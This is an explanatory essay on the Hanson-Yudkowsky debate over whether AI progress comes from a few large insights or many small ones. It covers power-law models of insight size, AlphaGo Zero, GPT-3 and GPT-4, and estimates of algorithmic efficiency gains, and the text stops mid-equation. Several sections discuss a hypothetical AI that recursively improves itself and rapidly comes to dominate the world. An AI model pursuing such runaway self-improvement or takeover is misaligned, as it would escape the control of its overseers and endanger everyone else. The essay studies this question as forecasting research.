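# How many insights stand between current AI and AGI, and can simple search find them?

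## What does it mean for AI progress to be lumpy?

Lumpiness is the degree to which a field's total progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones. Calculus is a standard example of a large insight. Newton developed it largely to describe motion, and it later made problems easier to solve across physics and engineering. Steam locomotives improved more gradually. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, the economist Robin Hanson recalls records of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800 onward. Speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly in those records, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total gain. Engineers can greatly improve a machine through many small fixes to parts such as valves and boilers, without any insight as large as calculus.

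AI forecasters disagree about which of these histories AI will resemble. The answer matters because a team that finds one decisive idea may leave its rivals behind, which finding one small fix among thousands probably would not allow.

Most of these arguments concern progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but writers use different thresholds for it. Hanson usually has in mind AI that can replace almost all human workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Hanson's main opponent on this question, has usually had in mind a system that can reprogram and improve itself.

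Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples until the output is good. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a network. Researchers can measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, a method with a gain of 2 halves the training compute needed.

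Hanson uses "content" for the small, separable features of a system, such as its knowledge of French verbs, and "architecture" for its most important and least separable features, such as the general scheme by which it learns any language. Machine-learning engineers use "architecture" more narrowly, for the layout of a neural network, so a new layout may be only a minor change to what Hanson calls architecture.

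### How the dispute arose

Through the second half of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one project would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their slang for this runaway improvement.

Hanson opened the main series in November with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart had seen what computers could do long before most people, and he meant his tools to help his team build better ones. He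 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas explained the failure. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence was a different kind of problem. On 8 December he said he had been asking himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

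Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, would soon control a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and guessed that about ten more major insights into the nature of intelligence were needed. Hanson answered that a mind is powerful mainly because it holds a lot of content. The audience favored the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterward, with many more people undecided. Hanson called this a "win" and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

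MIRI published the collected posts and a transcript in 2013. Hanson has maintained his position since then. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes him as still calling very lumpy technical advances "quite rare".

### What an insight is

Yudkowsky's post of 24 November 2008, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Both men worked with this definition.

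He illustrated it with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic one special case at a time. They first evolve the ability to add five, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything the creatures meet, so a general ability to add would bring no reproductive advantage and never evolves. That general ability is the insight they lack. Evolution does sometimes find something close to such an insight. The ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, could produce a far wider range of proteins than it was producing when it first appeared, which made a great many later adaptations easier to evolve.

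Yudkowsky distinguished insights from two other sources of sudden change, cascades and cycles. In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible, as farming led to trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. In a cycle, a step's output becomes its next input and the same step runs again. Insights often cascade but do not quite cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's original insight to get a calculus twice as powerful.

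In a comment under the post, Hanson accepted the definition and added that insights differ enormously in the range of problems they help with. He wrote that they probably follow something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. Broad insights give a permanent advantage, but narrow ones are useful only as long as their particular problems matter.

By this point the two agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Neither denied that both large and small insights exist. They disagreed about how much of total progress comes from the large ones.

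### The same disagreement in numbers

If the sizes of insights follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with smallest size m, then the fraction of insights larger than x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail index. Doubling x divides this fraction by 2^a, which is about 2.2 if a is 1.16, 4 if a is 2, and 8 if a is 3. Very large insights are therefore more common when the tail index is low.

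For any a above 1, the insights larger than x hold a share (m/x)^(a−1) of the total. Call the fraction of insights in that top group p, so that p = (m/x)^a, and substitute. The top fraction p holds a share of

p^(1 − 1/a).

Mark Newman derives this result in his review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, where the exponent is the tail index plus one. The shares move a long way over a modest range of a:

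| Tail index a | Share of the largest 1% | Share of the largest fifth | Share of the smaller half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 37% |

The top row is the familiar 80/20 rule. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives its exact exponent as 1 + log₄5, or about 2.16, in Newman's convention. In the bottom row, the smaller half of all insights adds up to more than the largest fifth.

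"Something like a power law" could fit either Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's, depending on the tail index. With an index of 1.16, the top 1% of insights account for more than half of all progress, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Hanson's view requires a higher index, and his later remarks imply one. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers in a field account for a relatively small fraction of its citations, and that most innovation is "lots of little things".

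The past record can also mislead when the index is low. At 2 or below, the variance of the distribution is infinite. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite too, and the largest few items make up essentially the whole total. A long run of modest insights is then weak evidence that no huge one is coming. For the same reason, one huge insight is weak evidence about the distribution. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, written about a decade after the blog debate, Hanson compares a single big AI result to a single big earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He grants that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

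No one has shown that insights follow the Pareto formula, so it is best treated as a way to state the disagreement precisely. Newman warns that several other skewed distributions resemble power laws, including the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. The citation data that Hanson offers as a measure of lumpiness fit a log-normal. Shares of the total gain also have to be calculated by adding the logarithms of the individual gains, because gains in efficiency multiply. Two methods with 3-fold and 5-fold gains give a 15-fold gain together if they do not interfere with each other.

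### Four properties that get confused

In 2008, Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur and how many of them AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how likely they are to be found in reasonable time. "Lumpy" covers at least four separate properties: how many insights there are, how unequal they are in size, when they occur, and whether one of them works without the others.

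The number of insights doesn't determine how unequal they are in size. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagines just twenty deep insights of equal size, each of which makes a system twice as effective. Together they multiply its power about a million times (2^20 is 1,048,576). By contrast, 100,000 insights that follow the 80/20 rule would be very unequal in size. But the top fifth, which would account for most of the gain, would still contain 20,000 ideas, far too many for one small team to find. Hanson's shorthand emphasizes number. He says that if intelligence has ten pieces, each must be big, and if it has 100,000, it is not simple.

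The chance that powerful AI arrives soon depends on how many discoveries it requires, even if the average wait is the same. In Hanson's example, that average is 200 years. If AI requires a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, or half a percent, which he concedes is high enough to justify some preparation. If it instead requires a hundred discoveries in sequence, each taking two years on average, the average total is still 200 years, but lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel. If the waits are independent, the typical deviation relative to the total shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, to about 10 percent, or 20 years either way. Arrival in the next five years is then close to impossible. This calculation assumes that all hundred steps lie ahead, and Hanson acknowledges that nobody has a good sense of how much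 research remains.

Small steps can also bunch together. Yudkowsky suggested that human intelligence came from a cascade in which each modest improvement happened to put the next within reach, so that evolution, working at a constant rate, "fell up the stairs". His example of a self-reinforcing cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fission in the reactor died away as long as each splitting atom set off fewer than one further split on average. Pulling a control rod out another twelve inches took no new idea, but it raised the average to 1.0006, and the reaction began to double every two minutes.

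Speakers most often leave out the property of dependence. Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that dialing 90 percent of a phone number correctly does not reach 90 percent of the person. Hanson agreed that at least one route to AI works this way. A whole-brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular scanned brain, is useless until it is nearly right and then works about as well as the original. A reader of Hanson's later post made the same point about the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the yield until the finished device produced 22 kilotons.

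Cases like these show that a jump in performance doesn't always come from a large insight, because the last of a thousand minor parts can make a machine work for the first time. Conversely, Hanson argues that big ideas usually need many small supporting ones before they are useful, and that the wait for these spreads a big idea's effect over years. Performance can therefore improve smoothly even when the supply of ideas is lumpy.

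Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, which concerns whether a single AI system does a very wide range of jobs or many specialized services divide them up. Either arrangement could result from one great discovery or from many small ones.

### Where one idea ends and the next begins

All of this assumes that we can count insights. Yudkowsky doubted it in the post that defined insights, where he wrote that discoveries are all dissimilar and that it is hard to find a "common currency" for them. Compute-equivalent gain gives a common unit for how much an AI method helps, but it doesn't measure how many ideas the method contains.

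It is hard to say, for example, how many insights went into the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. It combines several techniques, including three that researchers had already published in some version. Attention lets the network weigh, for each word, which other words bear on it. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps very deep networks train. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. The 2017 paper's contribution lay largely in how it combined these techniques and in what it left out. That could count as one insight, as three older ones plus a recombination, or as a dozen if the choices about word order and training schedule are included.

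How lumpy a history looks depends on how finely we divide its advances. Suppose a field has made ten advances, nine of them worth one unit of progress each and the transformer worth nine. The transformer then accounts for half of all progress. If we instead count the transformer as three advances worth three units each, the field has made twelve advances, and none accounts for more than a sixth of the same total.

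Even the division into three equal parts is arbitrary, because the parts depend on each other. If the network fails to train without any one of them, an engineer who measures each part's contribution by removing it will attribute the entire gain to each, for a total of three times what the transformer achieved. The line between architecture and content is similarly unclear. Hanson told Yudkowsky at Jane Street that he would call most of what might improve a mind "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", and that a million little pieces of architecture amount to content anyway.

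Hanson proposes measuring lumpiness by citations, which is appealing partly because papers are already separate units. He reasons that if machine learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be concentrated in fewer papers, but the pattern appears to be nearly the same in every discipline. However, a paper may contain several ideas or only a small part of one. Hanson also raises the more awkward possibility that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether its advance was large or small, and citation patterns would look alike even if some fields were much lumpier than others. He thinks this unlikely and says he would want to see clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields.

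## Why expect a few powerful insights, or many small ones?

*Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* spent much of its ninety minutes on what makes a brain powerful. Four days later, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He meant thinking in general, not thinking about particular topics.

In the scenario Hanson doubted, a team finds one powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams could, even if they pooled their results, and rebuilds itself to use it. After several rounds it learns so fast that within weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined. This could happen only if many powerful insights, or a single enormous one, were still undiscovered. In 2008 Yudkowsky had put the chance that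 one AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at more than 10 percent, while Hanson had put it at less than 1 percent.

Hanson did not count faster hardware as an insight. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a laptop's processor runs at about two billion cycles a second while neurons run at about 200, and that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But Hanson argued that every team would own such machines, so for one team to pull ahead, its machine would need a design the others lacked.

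Yudkowsky suspected Hanson of switching between claiming that nobody could build a mind much better than ours and claiming that many teams would build one together. Hanson accepted that far better minds are possible. He had "no doubt" that a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world, but he doubted that one or two discoveries could produce it. When he said the scenario required a whole series of powerful architectural insights, Yudkowsky replied that it seemed to need just one or two.

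Hanson's post answers six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights, then adds five of his own for thinking them rare.

### Evidence from human minds

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a common IQ factor. Yudkowsky took the pattern as a sign that intelligence doesn't consist of many little pieces, though he called it "pretty weak evidence". Hanson offered other explanations. Able people tend to marry each other, so unrelated talents end up in the same families. Skill at one task can also help with another, and brains may differ in some overall chemical resource.

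Small parts can produce such a correlation by themselves. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, and their scores correlate at about 0.5 even though the mind has no general factor. Yudkowsky himself argued at the debate that all healthy people have the same mental machinery, because if a machine needed ten genes and only half the population carried each one, only about 0.1 percent of people (0.5^10) would have all ten. If he is right, differences in IQ can't be differences in architecture, and Hanson's answer succeeds.

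Yudkowsky also pointed to specific failures of human reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and must say which ones to turn over to check a rule, such as that every even number has a vowel behind it. The right choice is the even numbers and the consonants, and most people get it wrong. Yudkowsky said that psychologists know a hundred failures of this kind, so there should be plenty of room to improve on the brain's design. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, that biases may not hurt people much in ordinary choices, and that cheaper computing will improve reliability without a new idea.

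The trade-off explains hasty mistakes better than it explains errors on the Wason task, which people fail even with plenty of time. But these failures show only that it's possible to reason better than humans do, not how many ideas that would take. Each separate fault might well need its own fix.

Hanson's list leaves out an argument that Yudkowsky made from the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90 percent of it to be junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the whole body, including the brain. He concluded that the brain probably doesn't embody a thousand deep mathematical insights. The genome's size does limit how much design the brain can contain, but only loosely, since 75 megabytes could hold 75,000 small adaptations of a kilobyte each. The limit also applies only to what people are born with, and not to the knowledge they have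 acquired by adulthood, which is a large part of what Hanson means by content.

### Chimpanzees and science

Yudkowsky relied more on the comparison with chimpanzees. Our ancestors split from theirs about five million years ago, which he thought too recent for much complex new machinery to have evolved. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. Yet humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees play almost no part in the economy, so a small change in design apparently had an enormous effect.

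Hanson attributed the difference to culture. Chimpanzees learn from each other a little, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until enough abilities support it, and then grows quickly. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans or trade with them, so the first species to reach that point gained all the benefits.

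This is a plausible alternative, but it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's explanation. Some change in the brain presumably made language possible. If that change was small, it fits his definition of an insight rather well, because it was a modest addition that made a vast range of problems easier. Hanson granted that something had happened to humans and asked how many more steps like it remain. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain and no clear difference in architecture. He also said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

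Hanson illustrated the value of accumulated culture with a thought experiment. If a group of humans with somewhat better brains lived isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have much more to build on. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection took millions of years to build up what other species know how to do, while humans can now produce comparable content in hours. In his view, the most valuable architecture would therefore be a general method for producing content, and a large stock of content would be little protection against a rival who could produce it a million times faster. Hanson objected that computers had been around for decades without much changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replied that they had been running spreadsheets, which are less powerful than the brain's algorithm.

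The two also argued about why chimpanzees cannot be scientists. Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, an ape who picked up some human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who did not go on to do research. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of science either, and nobody thinks they lack a piece of architecture. This is a good reply, because failure at science doesn't by itself show that a part is missing. Hanson also argued that most animals refuse to take orders, which is why people have domesticated so few of them. This may explain why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs, but obedience wouldn't give them abstract reasoning. When Yudkowsky asked directly whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that laboratories have many roles that don't require much intelligence.

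Yudkowsky also gave science as an example, since one invention allowed progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson answered that science needed enough people communicating with each other, that earlier groups had probably tried similar practices on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change. He is clearly right about brains, though his claim about earlier groups is more of a conjecture. But if a method of inquiry can speed up work in many fields without any change to the brain, then minds could reach at least one very broad insight with the architecture they already had, and an AI might find others of that kind.

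### A car or a city

Hanson's case starts from research on innovation, which he reads as showing that most value comes from small improvements and that broad innovations are rarer. He uses "intelligence" to cover basically all mental tasks, so a single discovery that greatly improved all of them would have to be one of the broadest in history.

This inference depends on treating intelligence as a collection of abilities rather than one mechanism, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this by analogy. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is better than other cities in thousands of little ways, so nobody can point to where its "betterness" is. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, whose "forwardness" sounds mysterious until one sees that the car is a machine with a design and a function.

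Hanson imagined planners building a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York has. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city is good mainly through the people in it and the specific things they do. But the desert city fails because its planners can't copy New York's residents, and that limit may not apply to minds. Software can copy content, and Yudkowsky expected the first capable AI to take much of what it needed from the internet. If copying is easy, a better layout matters far more. If the important content is hard to extract, or consists mainly of unwritten habits, Hanson's analogy holds.

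Hanson also argued from the three largest increases in humanity's growth rate, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He wrote that the first humans could not immediately support a larger population, and that only their ability to do so grew faster. He thought the same of farming and industry. He concluded that all three changes were mainly better ways of spreading innovations, and that any improvement in brain architecture must have worked mostly by helping innovations spread.

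Three events are a small sample, and only the first, the arrival of humans, involved new brains. Farmers and factory owners had much the same brains as the people before them, so farming and industry are weak evidence of how much a better brain is worth. The arrival of humans is also the case in which one species displaced its rivals. In 2013 Hanson himself called the three events a "useful, if weak" guide. Yudkowsky had complained the year before about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past events that suit it. Hanson answered that economists have tested their growth categories on many cases, while Yudkowsky relied on newly invented ones. That is a good reason to take economic history seriously, although economists have no cases of minds that can redesign themselves.

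### What AI research had shown by 2011

Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that researchers trying to build general intelligence concentrated on architecture, wrote their own code and took little from each other. He compared their projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Hanson replied that these researchers were a small community, that the vast majority of the field collected small insights, and that academia discourages large integrated projects because a small change to a big system is hard to publish. He also expected researchers to borrow more from each other as the field matured. Carmakers now have to design for existing roads and filling stations, which the inventors of the first cars didn't have to do.

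Hanson's answer has held up well. Researchers' choices of what to work on are weak evidence of what will succeed, and the field did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on transformers. Engineers now routinely start from models that other people have trained.

Hanson was less convincing when he appealed to the lore among older AI researchers that most new architectures are rearrangements of old ones. The transformer is arguably such a rearrangement, but it can still be a large insight, because Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require the parts to be new. Hanson acknowledged at the debate that someone might yet "find the right combination".

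Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that searched for useful rules and could modify itself. Its progress slowed and then stopped, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then built Cyc, a huge database of facts that his staff entered by hand. Yudkowsky argued that Cyc was supposed to take off once it held a lot of knowledge, and it hadn't. Hanson replied that it might still hold too little, or hold it in the wrong format. In 2008 he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the developers of today's leading systems haven't needed to.

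Lenat was right about the need for an immense amount of content, but his way of supplying it worked less well than training on text. Language models get their content that way. AI had lacked a general method for absorbing what people had already written, and such a method is closer to what Yudkowsky means by architecture. A language model fits both analogies from the debate, because it holds a city's worth of detail and a fairly simple machine put it there.

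Of Hanson's five reasons, the one about hardware has held up best. He wrote that most AI successes come when computing gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves only a little credit. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A year later, the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom. It succeeded largely because its creators found a way to run a familiar kind of network on graphics chips. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

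If cheap computing drives most progress, however, big ideas matter less than Yudkowsky thought, but small ideas don't matter more, because computing isn't an insight. Ideas and computing also depend on each other. One reader of the debate later imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and thought that people with only the papers would have got quite far quite quickly. Researchers have since tried to measure the contributions of ideas and computing separately.

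### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human experts' games and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

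Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to believe that knowledge accumulated over a long time would prevent rapid gains. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, but DeepMind's program got better after its designers threw all of it out. DeepMind also hadn't needed a market of specialist suppliers. Yudkowsky wrote that if other teams couldn't repeat the result, it was because they lacked Google's custom chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas.

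He also pointed out that in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that self-improvement would make AI progress very fast, but Go programs improved very fast without it. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

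Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at scattered tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than we do. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. Software that does a broad job usually combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, which arguably include the human brain.

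Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool, because it replaced a complicated combination of parts with a single one. Another reader found Hanson's view more convincing, but said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind.

The reply frustrated Yudkowsky. In a podcast that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson responded by proposing his citation test. He later conceded to AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, though not one out of line with the previous 70 years of computer innovation.

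Go suits Yudkowsky's argument unusually well. Its rules are fixed, and a computer can play millions of games against itself, so the program can produce its own content without observing anything outside the game. AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that accumulated human knowledge is always hard to replace, but it is much weaker evidence about subjects where facts have to come from experiments. Yudkowsky expected this objection and wanted its supporters to write it down, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it. Some evidence soon supported the objection instead, when DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, started by imitating human players.

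### One system for many tasks

Hanson took up the question of breadth in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many specialized services, such as translation or planning, which separate firms might often supply. Learning to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. Hanson thought economics was relevant because economists have studied for decades when firms make things themselves and when they buy them from others. Firms tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller units are usually more efficient, and Hanson thought this was why capitalism hadn't ended in the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels had predicted.

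Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from deep learning. A network that learns a whole task tends to beat a system that people have divided into parts. Shah therefore expected that services would come first, but that a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Hanson answered that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that much broader ones would need a lot more.

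Shah's forecast about the division of tasks looks better today. A single language model now does many jobs that used to need separate programs, including translation, which was one of Drexler's examples, but this doesn't show how many insights went into the model.

Yudkowsky thought that language models were relevant to his old dispute with Hanson. In September 2021, he discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagreed with him on much else. Yudkowsky said that Hanson hadn't expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, because Hanson thought developers would have to train systems for many specific domains. Humans can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and Yudkowsky took this as a hint that one architecture can cover many domains. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had expected.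 Ngo accepted that GPT-3 favored Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, Yudkowsky said he had been wrong to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each gain makes the next one easier. He had done so because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson, but he had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier and "in a more boring way", through rapid scaling. Developers could run 10,000 of Google's chips on a problem and get powerful capabilities without any self-improvement. He still expected self-improvement to take an AI much further once it was capable enough.

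This account weakens Hanson's case for specialized parts more than it supports Yudkowsky's case for insights. If a simple design becomes more capable mainly because its developers make it bigger, then some of the progress Yudkowsky expected from insights has come from scale. Ngo thought that anyone told in 2008 to expect such a surprise should have trusted the argument from self-improvement less. Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone would not lead to true AGI. Later models aren't a clean test of this, because developers changed their training methods while scaling up.

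### A hundred small changes, or almost none

In 2023 a reader reread the collected debate and scored its predictions by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. The reader thought Hanson had done a little better overall. Yudkowsky scored better on Cyc, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI developers would share improvements. The reader found the value of human knowledge too hard to call, since AlphaGo Zero had learned without it but GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model, had learned from a large share of everything people have written. The reader also searched the text for the argument about a car-design cortex and couldn't find it, although Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI with humanlike skill at a job such as biology research would be able to learn many other jobs.

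The reader sided with Hanson on the number of insights, citing GPT-4 as an example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that it improved on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things, not a few big ones. Another participant disagreed, saying the main difference was much more compute, along with engineering that let the training run on more chips but did little for performance in itself. They estimated that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took between zero and two concrete insights, as had the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. They bet that within two or three years, a system with very simple code would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency.

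OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret, so neither of them could check. Both descriptions could be true. The first system to reach a new level often contains makeshift fixes that engineers later find unnecessary, so a model may include a hundred changes of which only two matter much. Or all hundred may matter a little, and the code may still look simple because many of the choices concern the training data and numerical settings. Google credited 18 people with work on the data for PaLM 2, its language model of the same year, more than it credited with work on the architecture.

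The three years ended in 2026. By then, developers had published models that matched GPT-4 with much less training compute, and the code that defines such a network is short. But they also reported long lists of adjustments to the data and the training process, so either side could say it had won. To find out who was right, someone would have to remove the changes one at a time and measure how much each contributed.

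## How concentrated has AI's algorithmic progress been?

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used records of hundreds of language models to estimate the field's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which all new methods together had cut the training compute needed for the same performance. They concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over about the same period, developers increased the compute they used roughly ten-million-fold. The efficiency estimate doesn't show how concentrated the progress was, since a 22,000-fold gain could come from two discoveries or two hundred. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gain to particular ideas.

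### Removing one component at a time

The researchers started with a small modern transformer, removed one component at a time or replaced it with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same validation loss. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 5.3, the level used in their main small-scale comparison, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200.

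Most components mattered little. The schedule that sets how fast the network learns made almost no difference. Newer activation functions, which shape the output of each artificial neuron, and newer ways to represent word order helped slightly. Normalization and the choice of optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters) helped more, but neither halved the compute needed.

The gains also overlapped. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a memory of what came before. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it needed only 7.9 times less, a gain about a third smaller than predicted on a log scale. Several of the components help keep training stable, and a network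 that is already stable probably benefits less from another stabilizer.

The team then added other people's estimates for changes it hadn't tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, cut the compute needed about 2-fold. Better datasets cut it up to about 3-fold, and better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, about 1.6-fold. These bring the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain Ho's estimate.

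### Gains that grow with compute

The size of the experiments could explain the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, and compared how fast each kind improved. Text is partly unpredictable, so they assumed that no model can get its loss below 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of this floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

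The gap widens because extra compute helps the transformer more. With the team's reported scaling exponent of 0.093, ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's loss above the floor by about 19 percent. The two gaps imply a cut of only about 14 percent for the LSTM. This difference compounds with every further tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating from their fits, the researchers put the transformer's advantage at 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets. For 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they put it at 352-fold, even for a transformer with an early design and training recipe.

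The savings from most other changes depended little on model size. A modern transformer and one with older components improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the newer components gave roughly the same percentage saving at every size the team tested. The same was true of switching from the SGD optimizer to the newer Adam.

The other idea whose value grew was a way to divide a compute budget. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger networks and relatively little on more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after a model the team trained. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones. At 2023 compute budgets, the newer rule gave about a 3.7-fold efficiency gain.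 This estimate assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they had.

### Adding up the shares

Together, these estimates account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. Taking logarithms shows how much of it each idea contributed:

| Step | Gain | log₁₀ of gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
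| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two ideas therefore produced 88 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, which give each idea the same credit regardless of the order in which they were found. If a training run takes 16 hours, one fourfold gain cuts it to 4 hours and another cuts it to 1. The two ideas are equally good, but the first saved 12 hours and the second saved 3, and those savings would be swapped if engineers had found the ideas in the opposite order. Dividing 352 by 3,360 would give the transformer only about a tenth of the credit, because that method treats gains as if they added up rather than multiplied.

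They also correspond fairly well to what models can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the finding that a model's loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, L = A·C^(−α). If a task requires a model to get T tokens right in a row, its error rate ε is approximately L × T when errors are rare. It follows that

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT),

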